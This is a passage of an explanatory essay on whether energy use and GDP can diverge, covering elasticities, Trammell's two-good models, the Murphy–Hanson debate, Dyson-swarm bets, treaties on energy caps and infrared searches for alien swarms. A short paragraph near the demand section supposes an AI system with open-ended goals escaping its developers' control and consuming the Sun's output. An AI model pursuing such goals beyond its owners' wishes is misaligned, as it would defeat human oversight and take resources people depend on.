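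Koomey and Masanet argue that this is not the Jevons paradox, because demand is growing as a result of a new technology spreading rather than computing taking less energy. A simple calculation supports them when only electricity costs are considered. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of an AI service, halving the energy per operation lowers the price by 5 per cent. With a price elasticity of −0.7, use rises by less than 4 per cent, so nearly all the energy saving remains.

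But better chips usually make computing cheaper too. If the total price of computing halves along with the energy per operation, the same elasticity raises use by 62 per cent, and electricity use falls by only 19 per cent instead of 50. If the price elasticity were more negative than −1, electricity use would rise. Whether efficiency saves energy in AI therefore depends mostly on chip prices and on how much more AI people want when it gets cheaper.

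### Extending the record to the Sun

If energy use kept rising by 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent of GDP growth until it had grown by 13 orders of magnitude, GDP would have grown by about 18.6 orders of magnitude (13/0.7), and energy intensity would have fallen by a factor of about 370,000. Other elasticities from the historical record give very different answers.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | GDP growth implied by thirteen orders of energy growth |
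|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | World totals, 1820–1920 | 12.1 orders |
| 0.89 | Most of 185 countries, 1950–2014 | 14.6 orders |
| 0.7 | 99 countries, 1971–2010 | 18.6 orders |
| 0.4 | World average per person, 1971–2010 | 32.5 orders |

None of these is a forecast. The record covers 1.6 orders of magnitude of energy growth and two of GDP growth, but the calculation extrapolates over eight times as many orders of magnitude in energy. Over that range, a small error in the elasticity produces a very large error in the result.

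The calculation also uses an elasticity of 0.7, which predicts energy use from income, to predict income from energy use, with a slope of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Because countries with the same income differ a good deal in how much energy they use, predicting income directly from energy use gives a lower slope, 1.09 in the 2010 data. At that slope, energy growth of 13 orders of magnitude would go with GDP growth of about 14 orders. Neither slope shows that supplying more energy would produce the GDP growth.

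The data also come entirely from economies in which the consumers were human and workers were scarce. As people grew richer, they spent more on things like health care and education, which need relatively little energy. An automated economy that reinvested most of its output would build furnaces, robots and power stations, and its energy intensity might rise, as Britain's did in the nineteenth century.

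The historical record is a better guide to smaller increases in energy use. With an elasticity of 0.7, a hundredfold rise in energy use would correspond to a roughly 700-fold rise in GDP. If energy use again grew slightly faster than output, as it did between 1820 and 1920, GDP would rise only about 70-fold.

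## Why energy use and GDP can grow at different rates

Energy use is a physical total, and a joule in 2100 will be the same as a joule today. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of different goods and services, weighted by spending. If people spend little on energy, its supply can grow enormously while GDP barely grows. GDP could also keep growing on a fixed supply of energy, as long as people found ways to get more value from each joule.

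### How GDP averages growth

Suppose that the quantity of each good grows at a rate gᵢ, and that the good takes a share σᵢ of all spending. Real GDP then grows at

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + σ₃g₃ + …

If a good takes 20 per cent of spending and its quantity grows by 1 per cent, it adds 0.2 per cent to GDP. Statisticians keep updating the shares, a method called chain-weighting, because fixed prices eventually give absurd results. The physicist Jess Riedel gives the example of the transistor. If one cost about $1,000 in 1949, the 10²¹ or so that factories now make each year would be worth 10²⁴ dollars at the old price, billions of times world GDP. Chain-weighting avoids this because it weights the growth in transistors by their share of spending, which has always been small because their price fell almost as fast as their number grew.

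### A good that doubles every year

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has built several examples in which GDP hardly responds to explosive growth in production. The simplest comes from Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, and has only two goods. Everyone's well-being, or utility, is

U = ln x₁ + x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the goods. An extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1, while an extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, which shrinks as people get more of it. People buy both goods until the ratio of prices matches the ratio of these values, so p₁/p₂ = 1/x₁, or p₁x₁ = p₂. Total spending on good 1 therefore always equals the price of a single unit of good 2, however plentiful good 1 becomes.

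At first the economy makes only good 1, and output grows by 2 per cent a year. When output of good 1, x₁, reaches 1, a new technology automates all production and makes good 2 possible. Productivity then grows by 30 per cent a year for 14 years, and all the extra capacity goes into good 2. People then have one unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2, so good 1 accounts for one sixty-seventh of spending. From then on, output of good 1 doubles every year and output of good 2 stays the same. GDP grows by 100/67, or 1.5 per cent a year, which is slower than the 2 per cent before the new technology. Without good 2, GDP would be doubling every year, but everyone would be worse off.

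Suppose good 1 is energy. In 44 years its supply would grow by a factor of 2⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10¹³, roughly the ratio of the Sun's whole output to humanity's present energy use. GDP would grow by a factor of 1.9, or only 1.6 if statisticians updated the shares continuously instead of once a year.

The example shows that such a gap is possible, but it relies on strong assumptions. People in it consume energy directly and soon have little use for more. Good 2 takes no energy to make, and extra energy can't increase its output. In the real economy, most energy goes into making or moving other things, so a vast increase in the energy supply would probably raise the output of many goods at once.

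### Why the order of inventions matters

Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP depends on the path an economy takes as well as on where it ends up. Suppose an economy makes only food, and output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. People can enjoy only so much of either, so as food becomes abundant they spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls further. People then have as much food as they would if nobody had invented quartets, but measured GDP is lower than it would have been.

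The same thing can happen with energy. Two histories could begin and end in the same state, with energy supply rising a thousandfold in both but at different times. If the rise comes when energy accounts for 20 per cent of spending, it multiplies GDP by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, compared with 1.4 if energy accounts for 5 per cent.

Real GDP avoids this problem only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and spends the same fraction of income on each good, however rich they are. But a starving person spends nearly all their income on food, while a billionaire spends almost none. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell says that without these conditions, measured growth between the same two states of the economy could be any number. Trammell also imagines a medieval economy that produces only horses. If GDP doubles whenever the quantity of every good doubles, this economy would count as larger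 than modern America's once it had enough horses. Yet many people would prefer an ordinary American income to any number of horses.

GDP still works well for comparing countries in the same year, or the same country in nearby years, because the available goods are much the same. It is least reliable for comparing today's economy with a future economy a million times larger that makes things nobody has invented yet.

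In another of Trammell's models, the output of every good accelerates until the good is free and unlimited, but GDP grows at a constant rate. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. Books already work a little like this. Anyone can download unlimited free copies of *The Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books.

Trammell thinks GDP growth could still be fast. If machines automate everything, the middle half of Trammell's range for the peak growth rate is ten to a trillion times today's rate. Trammell also gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will hold GDP back before its growth rate has risen tenfold. Overall, Trammell gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate. These are personal guesses, and the wide range suggests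 that economic theory does little to narrow them.

### Baumol's cost disease

Four musicians need as long to play a Beethoven quartet today as they did in 1820, while a factory worker produces many times more per hour. Musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts, a growing share of spending goes to an activity whose productivity hardly rises, and average growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

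People usually apply the idea to AI by looking for work that machines cannot do. If AI makes everything else abundant, most spending eventually goes to the remaining human work, and GDP grows only as fast as that work does. One objection is that machines may eventually be able to do all of it. Trammell's examples don't depend on such work. Machines make both goods in the two-good economy, and GDP still slows because the technology that automated production also introduced a good whose output later stopped growing.

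Riedel commented that this was still basically Baumol's effect, and that it resulted mainly from the shape of the utility function rather than from automation or new products. GDP growth would slow in the same way, Riedel argued, if good 2 had always been available, its productivity had grown slowly, and people had not wanted any until they had enough of good 1. Riedel therefore thought the past was a reasonable guide to growth after full automation, and expected GDP to grow rapidly as long as some people had unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

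Trammell accepted the comparison with Baumol but not the conclusion. The advances that automate existing work will probably also create products that nobody could otherwise make, so what people want to buy could easily change at the same time. Even so, Trammell said it would be surprising if this effect alone cancelled out the boost to growth.

Riedel seems right about the mechanism, since a different utility function would remove the slowdown. But this dependence on the utility function makes past growth a weaker guide than Riedel suggests. Nobody has observed how people spend when they are thousands of times richer, and future spending shares depend on that.

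### A Dyson sphere or a fivefold rise in GDP

*Which occurs first*, a post on LessWrong, describes a bet on whether humanity will build a Dyson sphere before real GDP rises fivefold. The writer bet on the sphere and thinks people overestimate its difficulty compared with that of the rise in GDP. Gabe Weil, a law professor, bet on GDP. They count a Dyson sphere as built once humanity uses more than 17 exawatts, about 850,000 times as much as now. If GDP grew by 3.2 per cent a year, the American average between 1929 and 2024, it would take about 51 years to rise fivefold. Energy use would have to double every 2.6 years to reach 17 exawatts in that time.

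One commenter objected that building a Dyson sphere would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold. Construction counts towards GDP as investment, but how much it adds depends on its share of spending. Suppose that energy and everything that grows with it, such as collectors, robots and launchers, take a constant share S of spending. If all of this grows 850,000-fold while the rest of the economy does not grow, GDP grows by a factor of 850,000^S.

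| Share of spending (S) | Growth in GDP by the time energy use reaches 17 exawatts | Growth in energy use by the time GDP has risen fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7-fold | more than the Sun's whole output |
| 8% | 3-fold | 550 million-fold |
| 12% | 5.1-fold | 670,000-fold |
| 20% | 15-fold | 3,100-fold |
| 50% | 920-fold | 25-fold |

The Dyson sphere comes first only if the share stays below about 12 per cent, and growth in the rest of the economy lowers that limit. If energy use grew at 0.48 a year, the slower of Binder's two rates, it would pass 17 exawatts in 28 years. The rest of the economy would grow by a factor of 2.4 in that time at the historical 3.2 per cent a year, so the share would have to stay below 6 per cent.

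The share stays constant only if the price of a collector falls in proportion to the rise in the number of collectors. That is possible, and something close to it happened with transistors, but over many decades and in an economy that was mostly doing other things. Building collectors fast enough to win this bet would take a large part of the world's metal, machinery and robots, at least in the early years, and Binder's rate assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. If half of all spending went into the project, GDP would have risen fivefold by the time energy use had grown only 25-fold, to about 500 terawatts.

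The commenter is wrong that a Dyson sphere must come with a huge rise in GDP, but probably right about who would win the bet. The sphere would be most likely to come first if a small group of machines copied themselves in space, using materials and energy that nobody on Earth was competing for, and if people on Earth had little interest in buying what the machines made.

### Growing on a fixed supply of energy

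In the opposite case, an economy reaches a limit on its energy use, perhaps because of waste heat, but its GDP keeps growing. Murphy's post *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) attributes the gap between GDP growth and energy growth to better efficiency and to activities such as finance that are not directly tied to energy use. Murphy argues that neither can support growth for ever.

Murphy's best-known version of the argument is *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), which reconstructs from memory a dinner conversation with an unnamed economics professor. The economist soon accepts that energy use on Earth must level off, but expects GDP to keep growing as energy becomes too cheap to matter. Murphy replies that energy makes up about a tenth of GDP and that every activity needs some of it. He argues that if energy's share kept shrinking, one person could eventually buy the whole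 supply and bring the economy to a halt. People would pay more for energy to prevent this, so its share must have a minimum, which the economist suggests is 1 per cent. Murphy concludes that once the share has fallen that far, the other 99 per cent of the economy can no longer grow, and trying to expand it would only cause inflation.

In the 2022 article, Murphy supposes that half of the economy depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and that GDP keeps rising tenfold every century. The physical share would fall to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200. Food, energy and materials would become almost free, which Murphy considers absurd for things people cannot live without. If the non-physical share could never exceed 75 per cent, GDP would double once more and then stop growing.

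One buyer is unlikely to corner the energy supply. Air is essential and free, yet nobody has cornered it. Anyone who tried to buy all the energy would drive up its price with every purchase and would probably run out of money first. Energy would be scarcer than air if its supply had reached a limit, but scarcity alone does not give one buyer control of a market.

There is a more serious problem with the step from a floor on energy's share to an end to growth. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, gives a standard counterexample called a Cobb–Douglas function:

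U = EᵃN¹⁻ᵃ

Here E is energy, N is everything else and a is a constant between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, energy's share of income is always a, however large N becomes. If a is 1 per cent and N grows tenfold while energy stays fixed, U still grows 9.8-fold. Energy becomes much more expensive relative to other goods, but this is not general inflation. The formula for GDP gives the same result, with GDP growing at 99 per cent of the growth rate of N.

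Hanson agrees with Murphy that growth must end, but for a different reason. He expects improvements in design to bring ever smaller benefits, and finds it hard to believe that people could value a virtual world a billion times more after 529 years of improvement at 4 per cent a year. After the dinner, Murphy conceded that a better life from the same energy would be a form of economic growth, and that it might continue for thousands of years, though he doubted it could do so at 2 per cent a year. By then they disagreed mostly about how much more value people could get from each joule.

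### When a limit on energy limits output

Economists can make this dispute precise with a CES production function, in which the elasticity of substitution is constant. This elasticity, ε, measures how easily firms can replace energy with other inputs when its price rises. In a simple form,

Y = [(AE)^ρ + (BN)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ε = 1/(1 − ρ)

where Y is output, E is energy, N is all other inputs, and A and B are the levels of technology that make each more productive. If ε is less than 1, ρ is negative. As N grows without limit, (BN)^ρ then shrinks to zero and Y approaches AE. However many machines and workers the economy adds, output can never exceed AE. If energy supply is fixed and A also has a maximum, output has a maximum too.

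If ε equals 1, the function becomes Hanson's and the limit disappears. It also disappears if ε is greater than 1, because other inputs can then replace energy entirely.

Inoue, Taniguchi and Yamada (2020), in *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change*, used a function of this kind to study 12 rich countries between 1978 and 2005. Their estimates of ε ranged from about 0.41 to 0.68. In the CES function, energy's share of spending is s = (AE/Y)^ρ. Rearranging this shows how far output could rise with energy and A both fixed:

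AE/Y = s^(−ε/(1−ε))

The table shows the result for two values of energy's share. One column uses a figure from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, which puts energy costs at about 4 per cent of the American national accounts. The other uses the 8 per cent of costs that Csereklyei and colleagues reported.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum growth in output if energy's share is 4% | Maximum growth in output if energy's share is 8% |
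|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.41 | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 25-fold | 12.5-fold |
| 0.68 | 930-fold | 210-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Within the measured range, output could rise from sixfold to over 900-fold before a fixed energy supply stopped its growth. The estimates come from fairly small changes in modern economies, so they are weak evidence of where the limit lies, but they do suggest that there is a limit unless A keeps rising.

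As output approached the limit, energy would take a growing share of spending, eventually almost all of it. Growth would stop because energy had become too expensive, whereas Murphy worries about it becoming too cheap.

The level of energy-saving technology, A, rises when energy is scarce. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, find that American firms could hardly replace energy with other inputs in the short run, but that energy-saving technology advanced quickly after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A companion paper, *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), builds a model in which this response makes energy much easier to replace in the long run and keeps its share of costs fairly stable. Such an economy looks like Hanson's example, but if energy supply is fixed and ε is below 1, output can grow in the long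 run only as fast as A does.

Whether A has a maximum depends on what people want to buy. Murphy points out that electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient and that the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Metal production is also close to its limits. Computing is further from its limits, so the economy would have more room to grow if people mostly bought computing. If A could rise another tenfold, ε were 0.5 and energy's share were 8 per cent, output could grow 125-fold, which would take about 160 years at 3 per cent a year.

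These physical limits constrain how many kilograms, lumens or calculations we can get per joule, but they don't directly limit how much people value them. A better novel takes no more energy to print than a worse one, and the economist at Murphy's dinner made the same point about desserts. Value per joule has a maximum only if people eventually stop caring much about further improvements. That seems likely, but it is a claim about psychology that doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

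The CES function also shows why much more energy might add little to GDP. If energy had an 8 per cent share and became unlimited while other inputs stayed the same, output would rise by only 6 to 19 per cent across the range of elasticities that Inoue and colleagues measured. Losing energy would affect output much more than gaining it. At an elasticity of 0.1 and a share of 4 per cent, halving the energy supply would cut output by 29 per cent, while doubling it would add less than half a per cent. This supports Ayres and Warr's view that energy matters more than its cost suggests. INSEAD Knowledge cites Germany in 2022, when wholesale gas prices rose by nearly 400 per cent after Russian supplies stopped, and makers of chemicals, glass and metals cut production or moved elsewhere.

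In an automated economy the other inputs would mostly be machines, and more energy would help to make more of them. Energy and N would then grow together, and output would grow with them. Only inputs that machines could not copy, such as land or people's time, would hold output back.

### Energy as a measure of size

In the interview with Handmer, Patel suggests that raw energy use might in the long run be a better measure of a civilisation's size than GDP, an argument Patel credits partly to the writer Gwern. If a data centre did the work of thousands of geniuses, the national accounts would record the spending on its chips and electricity and the price of its output. Competition could push that price close to the cost of running the machines, far below what people would have earned for the same work. GDP might then fall even as the economy produced much more of what people value.

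This is right about GDP at current prices, but real GDP corrects for falling prices. If AI does a lawyer's work for a hundredth of the fee, statisticians who measure prices properly will record the same amount of legal work as before. Once legal work is a tiny share of spending, though, even a thousandfold increase in it adds almost nothing to real GDP, as with good 1 in Trammell's example.

Statisticians could correct some of GDP's other faults. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures have understated American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Better data would close it, but GDP would still depend on the order of inventions.

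Two economies in the same state use the same amount of energy, whatever their histories. Energy use is also the right measure for many questions about a very large economy, such as how much it warms its planet or what share of a star's light it captures. Epoch AI doubts that GDP can show when people will reach the stars or be able to copy their minds into computers. Trammell recommends tracking energy use to see how fast humanity is using up the universe's resources, and other measures to see how well people are living.

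The choice of measure already affects bets about AI. *Explosive Growth Bet* (Caplan, 2023) describes two bets Matthew Barnett has made on explosive growth by 2043. In his bet with Ted Sanders, Barnett wins if either world GDP or world primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 per cent in a single year. In a similar bet with Caplan, only GDP counts. If energy use doubled in a year while taking 4 per cent of spending, the increase would add at most about 4 per cent to GDP. Barnett would beat Sanders, but would need much faster growth elsewhere in the economy to beat Caplan.

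A larger bet also relies on GDP alone. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 that, by the end of 2033, American real GDP per person will rise at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year. The terms count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

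National accounts treat the electricity that runs an AI system as a business cost and the electricity that heats a home as consumption. If AI systems came to own property and spend money for their own purposes, somebody would have to decide whether their purchases counted toward GDP. Human consumption could stagnate while the machines' activity grew enormously, and GDP might show either stagnation or growth depending on that decision, whereas energy use would include both human and machine activity.

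Energy use doesn't measure what the energy achieves. A city that replaces its old light bulbs with LEDs gets the same light for about a tenth of the electricity, but its economy would appear to shrink if measured by energy use. A country that burned gas in an empty field would appear to grow. If chips became 100 times more efficient, an economy could do 100 times as much computing with the same energy. Current energy use also leaves out accumulated knowledge and the bridges, houses and machines built with past energy.

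## Who would want so much energy

An economy that could double its energy supply every year or two would keep doing so only if somebody wanted what the energy was used to make. One reader of Binder's series argued that companies make things today because a person at the end of the supply chain will want them, so as long as people stay in control, output should grow only as fast as people want more. The reader asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy doubled every month.

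Another reader compared the economy to a game in which a player lands on an alien planet and builds larger and larger automated factories, which grow even though the native animals buy nothing. But the animals don't own the factories, and the question was about a world where people do. A better answer was that people in control might always have uses for more output, such as arms races or remaking the world to fit a religion. The first reader agreed that this could happen but thought it was far from ordinary economic growth, and that seems right. Consumer demand alone cannot account for a Dyson swarm, so any forecast of one depends on other motives.

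The table gives rough estimates of how far each motive could take energy use, and who could hold it back.

| Source of demand | Energy use it could reach | Multiple of present use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wealthy American's living standard for everyone | 200 terawatts | 10 | whoever shares out the output |
| Rivalry between countries, on Earth | about 2 petawatts | 100 | governments |
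| A megawatt of personal consumption each | 8 petawatts | 400 | consumers, within limits on heat |
| Sending a billion people to other stars in a century | 14 exawatts | 700,000 | governments and private owners |
| Owners who reinvest nearly everything | the whole Sun | 19 trillion | owners and tax authorities |
| Digital minds that may copy themselves freely | the whole Sun | 19 trillion | lawmakers and owners of computers |
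| AI systems with open-ended goals | the Sun, then other stars | over 19 trillion | AI developers and regulators |

### What people could use themselves

Binder estimates that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 200 terawatts. Cheap production would also let people afford new things, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. But a robot uses only about a kilowatt, so ten robots for each of the world's 8.3 billion people would add about 83 terawatts.

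Travel takes much more. A private jet burns around a tonne of fuel an hour, so somebody who flew for two hours a day would average about a megawatt. If everyone did, energy use would reach 8 petawatts. Beyond that, people would start to run out of time in the day to use more. An equal share of the Sun's output would give each person 2,300 times as much power as all of humanity uses now, and it is hard to think how one person could use that much for their own comfort.

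Some people want more than their neighbours have, and that desire has no natural limit. New products can also revive demand. Richer people are usually more willing to give up some consumption for safety, because another purchase matters less to them, but Trammell told Epoch AI that new goods can reverse this tendency. Many recent goods, however, such as streamed films, use very little energy.

### Saving for later

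Owners might not want to consume the output yet. They could reinvest it so that they or their heirs have more later. Economists often work out how much people would save with a model named after Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928. Suppose that reinvesting everything would make the economy grow at a rate r. A unit of output saved now becomes eʳᵗ units after t years, but each of those is worth less to the owner, who will be richer by then and who also discounts the future. The best plan balances the two effects, which gives

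g = (r − ρ) / η

Here g is the growth rate of both output and consumption, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of the next unit if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. The share of output saved is g/r, which is close to 1/η when ρ is small.

Most estimates of η fall between 1 and 2. When Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 economists in 2018, the most common answer was 1 and the average was 1.35. The table uses 0.59 a year for r, which is Binder's figure for emergency operation with realistic delays, and 10 per cent a year for ρ. That discount rate is high, but it might suit people who feared that a catastrophe would soon destroy their savings. The last row shows people who care much less about getting richer.

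| η | Share of output saved | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years to reach the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.49 | 1.4 | 62 |
| 1.5 | 55% | 0.33 | 2.1 | 94 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.25 | 2.8 | 125 |
| 10 | 8% | 0.05 | 14 | 620 |

The formula assumes that people always want to consume more. Consumption grows as fast as output, so saving only delays the point at which someone must want to consume it all. With an η of 1.5, after a trillionfold rise in consumption, an extra unit would be worth 10⁻¹⁸ times as much as it is today. The model's ideal saver would keep saving because there would be so many extra units, but a real owner might lose interest long before then. Nobody has measured η for people a thousand times richer than today's rich.

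However, a few very patient owners could be enough. Suppose they start with 1 per cent of the world's equipment and reinvest everything, so their equipment grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while everyone else reinvests half and their equipment grows at 0.4. The patient owners would hold most of the equipment after eleven and a half years. Binder similarly expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output, because those that did not would fall behind.

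### Minds, rivals and starships

The number of consumers could grow too. The human population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. Even at that rate, with each person using 10 kilowatts, about what an American uses now, it would take nearly 1,500 years for people to need the Sun's whole output.

Digital minds could multiply as fast as factories could make computers. If each could earn enough to pay for a copy of itself, their numbers would grow until another copy could no longer cover its costs. Whether that happens depends largely on laws about who may make copies and whether copies can own property or vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists digital beings worthy of moral consideration among the challenges that will force society to make decisions that are hard to reverse.

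Governments might want more output to outdo one another. Binder points out that an automated economy would need no workers to build weapons and few soldiers to use them, so a small state with a large robot industry could outgun a populous one. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would have four times the rival's output. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology.

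Each rival wants more energy than the other, so their demand could keep rising for as long as the rivalry lasted. On Earth, however, the heat from each side's industry would warm both sides' territory, and a rise in energy use much beyond a hundredfold would hurt the winner as well. Destroying an enemy also takes little energy. All the world's nuclear weapons would release roughly as much as humanity uses in a week, and a country that could reliably use a few of them might feel safe beside a far larger neighbour. In recent years, governments have spent only 2 to 3 per cent of world GDP on their armed forces.

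Space travel could use far more energy than personal comfort does. Reaching a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 450 terajoules per kilogram. If each traveller needed 100 tonnes of ship, moving a billion people to other stars over a century would take 14 exawatts, before any losses or the energy needed to slow down. This is one part in 27 million of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to send probes to every galaxy within reach needs as much energy as the Sun emits in six hours. Spreading the launches over a thousand years would take less than a millionth of the Sun's output, so the plan requires a full swarm only if the launches must happen quickly.

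Demand for computation has no obvious limit. Someone who wanted to simulate whole histories in detail, or who valued computing for its own sake, could use any amount of power. So could an AI system with an open-ended goal, such as making as many of something as possible or being as certain as possible of keeping what it has. The comparison with the alien planet fits such an AI well, since nobody has to buy anything. But developers would have to build the system, by accident or on purpose, and either lose control of it or let it carry on. An AI that did what its owners asked would use only as much energy as they wanted it to.

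### Whether rivals could agree to stop

Binder thinks competition makes restraint unstable. Any country that refused the robots on its own would fall behind its neighbours. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, Binder argues, they would still have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation to break the agreement would never go away. The subject came up again in the interview with Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast.

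How unstable an agreement is depends on how quickly its members could spot a cheat and respond. If a country with 1 per cent of the world's output doubled it every year while everyone else stood still, it would match the rest combined in about six and a half years, which leaves time for diplomacy, sanctions or sabotage. If it doubled its output every 16 days, it would catch up in three and a half months. Solar farms and hot power stations are easy to see from orbit, so a limit on energy use would be easier to check than a limit on software. Factories in the asteroid belt would be much harder to inspect.

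A shared cap is also easier to accept than a ban, because rivals who stop at the same level keep the same relative strength. The nuclear powers have cut their stockpiles from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, partly through treaties, without giving up deterrence. A cap of 2,000 terawatts on the heat released on Earth would still allow each person 240 kilowatts, 100 times the present average.

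Heat is the clearest case for a tax. Each country gets all the benefit of its own power stations but suffers only part of the warming, as with carbon dioxide, so every country has a reason to use too much energy. A tax on heat would push heavy industry into space, where it would keep growing. Slowing that growth would take a separate charge on the sunlight that owners collect. Ramsey's formula gives a rough estimate of the charge needed. If the charge took half the return on new equipment and people consumed the proceeds, growth at an η of 1.5 would fall from 0.33 to 0.13 a year, which is still a doubling every five years. Stopping growth altogether would take a charge of 83 per cent of the return.

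Property rules could remove some of the reason to rush. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it doesn't settle how much sunlight each may collect. Another Forethought podcast discusses the advantages of moving first, such as getting scarce orbital slots and having more chances to learn from mistakes, and how they might shape a grand bargain between the United States and China. If countries agreed on their shares of sunlight in advance, none would lose its share by waiting. The agreement wouldn't limit the total amount of sunlight collected, however, since each country could still use its full share.

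Binder's argument is strong against any country that holds back alone, but weaker against an agreement that the leading powers enforce together, especially one reached before any of them has pulled far ahead.

### Ten futures a thousand years ahead

In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) imagined the next thousand years without assuming endless growth, to help astronomers decide what signs of alien technology to look for. They described possible societies by whether resources are scarce, how many people rule and whether power is hierarchical, then combined these with choices about technology and discarded contradictory combinations. Claude drafted descriptions of the ten that remained, and the researchers worked out what each society would need and build.

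Energy use has levelled off or collapsed in several of the ten societies. Three are stable without growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four are still growing, only one of them rapidly. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) give each society's yearly energy use in a companion paper with the same main title, and the table converts these figures into watts.

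| Scenario | What has happened | Power | Multiple of present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | People live by simple tools and crafts | 1 TW | 0.05 |
| Restoration | Simple local technology has followed a collapse | 10 TW | 0.5 |
| Golden Age | Resources are abundant and power is decentralised | 25 TW | 1.3 |
| Ouroboros | Oligarchs rule after an AI catastrophe | 60 TW | 3 |
| Big Brother is Watching | An autocrat rations scarce resources | 60 TW | 3 |
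| Out of Eden | Supporters of technology have moved into space | 60 TW | 3 |
| Transhumanism | People have re-engineered Earth's life and Mars | 95 TW | 5 |
| Wild West | Countries and firms compete for scarce resources | 250 TW | 13 |
| Sword of Damocles | Fragile technology keeps everyone alive | 630 TW | 32 |
| Deus Ex Machina | Sentient AI has left Earth to build megastructures | 320 PW | 16,000 |

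Even the last of these uses only one part in 1.2 billion of the Sun's output. The society in Golden Age has settlements in the outer solar system but uses little more energy than we do, so spreading through space doesn't have to take vast amounts of power.

The researchers say the scenarios are not forecasts and assign them no probabilities. They also suspect some bias, because all ten scenarios keep recognisable humans and a living Earth. Energy use in the fastest-growing scenario rises by just under 1 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 0.48 a year would reach the same level in 20 years. The exercise is useful mainly for showing that people can describe a rich, spacefaring society in detail without giving it a Dyson swarm.

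### Searches for alien swarms

If other civilisations used all the energy of their stars, astronomers might see the waste heat. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (NASA Technosignatures Workshop, 2018) describes early searches for this heat, which used an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Jugaku and Nishimura found no nearly complete swarm around any of 545 Sun-like stars within 82 light-years. Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources across the whole sky and found no good candidates.

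Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, has searched far more stars. It compares visible starlight measured by the European satellite Gaia with infrared light measured by NASA's WISE telescope. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022) found that, of 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years, fewer than one in 50,000 could have a swarm at 300 K that captured 90 per cent of the star's light, which means five at most. Among 290 million stars out to 16,000 light-years, the limit was weaker, at about one in 1,250, which would allow more than 200,000 swarms. The limits are weaker still for swarms that capture less of the light, because dust around a star also absorbs light and glows in the infrared.

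Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, then searched five million stars within 980 light-years for individual candidates. They kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at its two longest wavelengths and compared each with 220,745 models of stars partly hidden by swarms. The modelled swarms were at 100 to 700 K and captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars matched a model well. Removing stars in dusty nebulae, weak detections and blurred images left seven candidates, all M dwarfs, which are small, dim red stars.

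A young star often has a warm disc of dust around it. In a later paper from the project, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three similar stars, labelled H to J, but found no sign of youth in the candidates they studied. The heat could still have come from something behind the stars, because WISE's images are so coarse at long wavelengths that a star and a distant galaxy can merge into one dot. Andrew Blain's *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) questioned the candidates on these grounds, and later observations have mostly supported this objection.

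| Candidates | What astronomers have found |
|---|---|
| D and E | a galaxy almost directly behind each star |
| G | an active galaxy behind the star |
| B and C | strong signs of a background object |
| A | a nearby radio source, which suggests a galaxy |
| H and J | marginal signs of a background object |
| F and I | no obvious background object so far |

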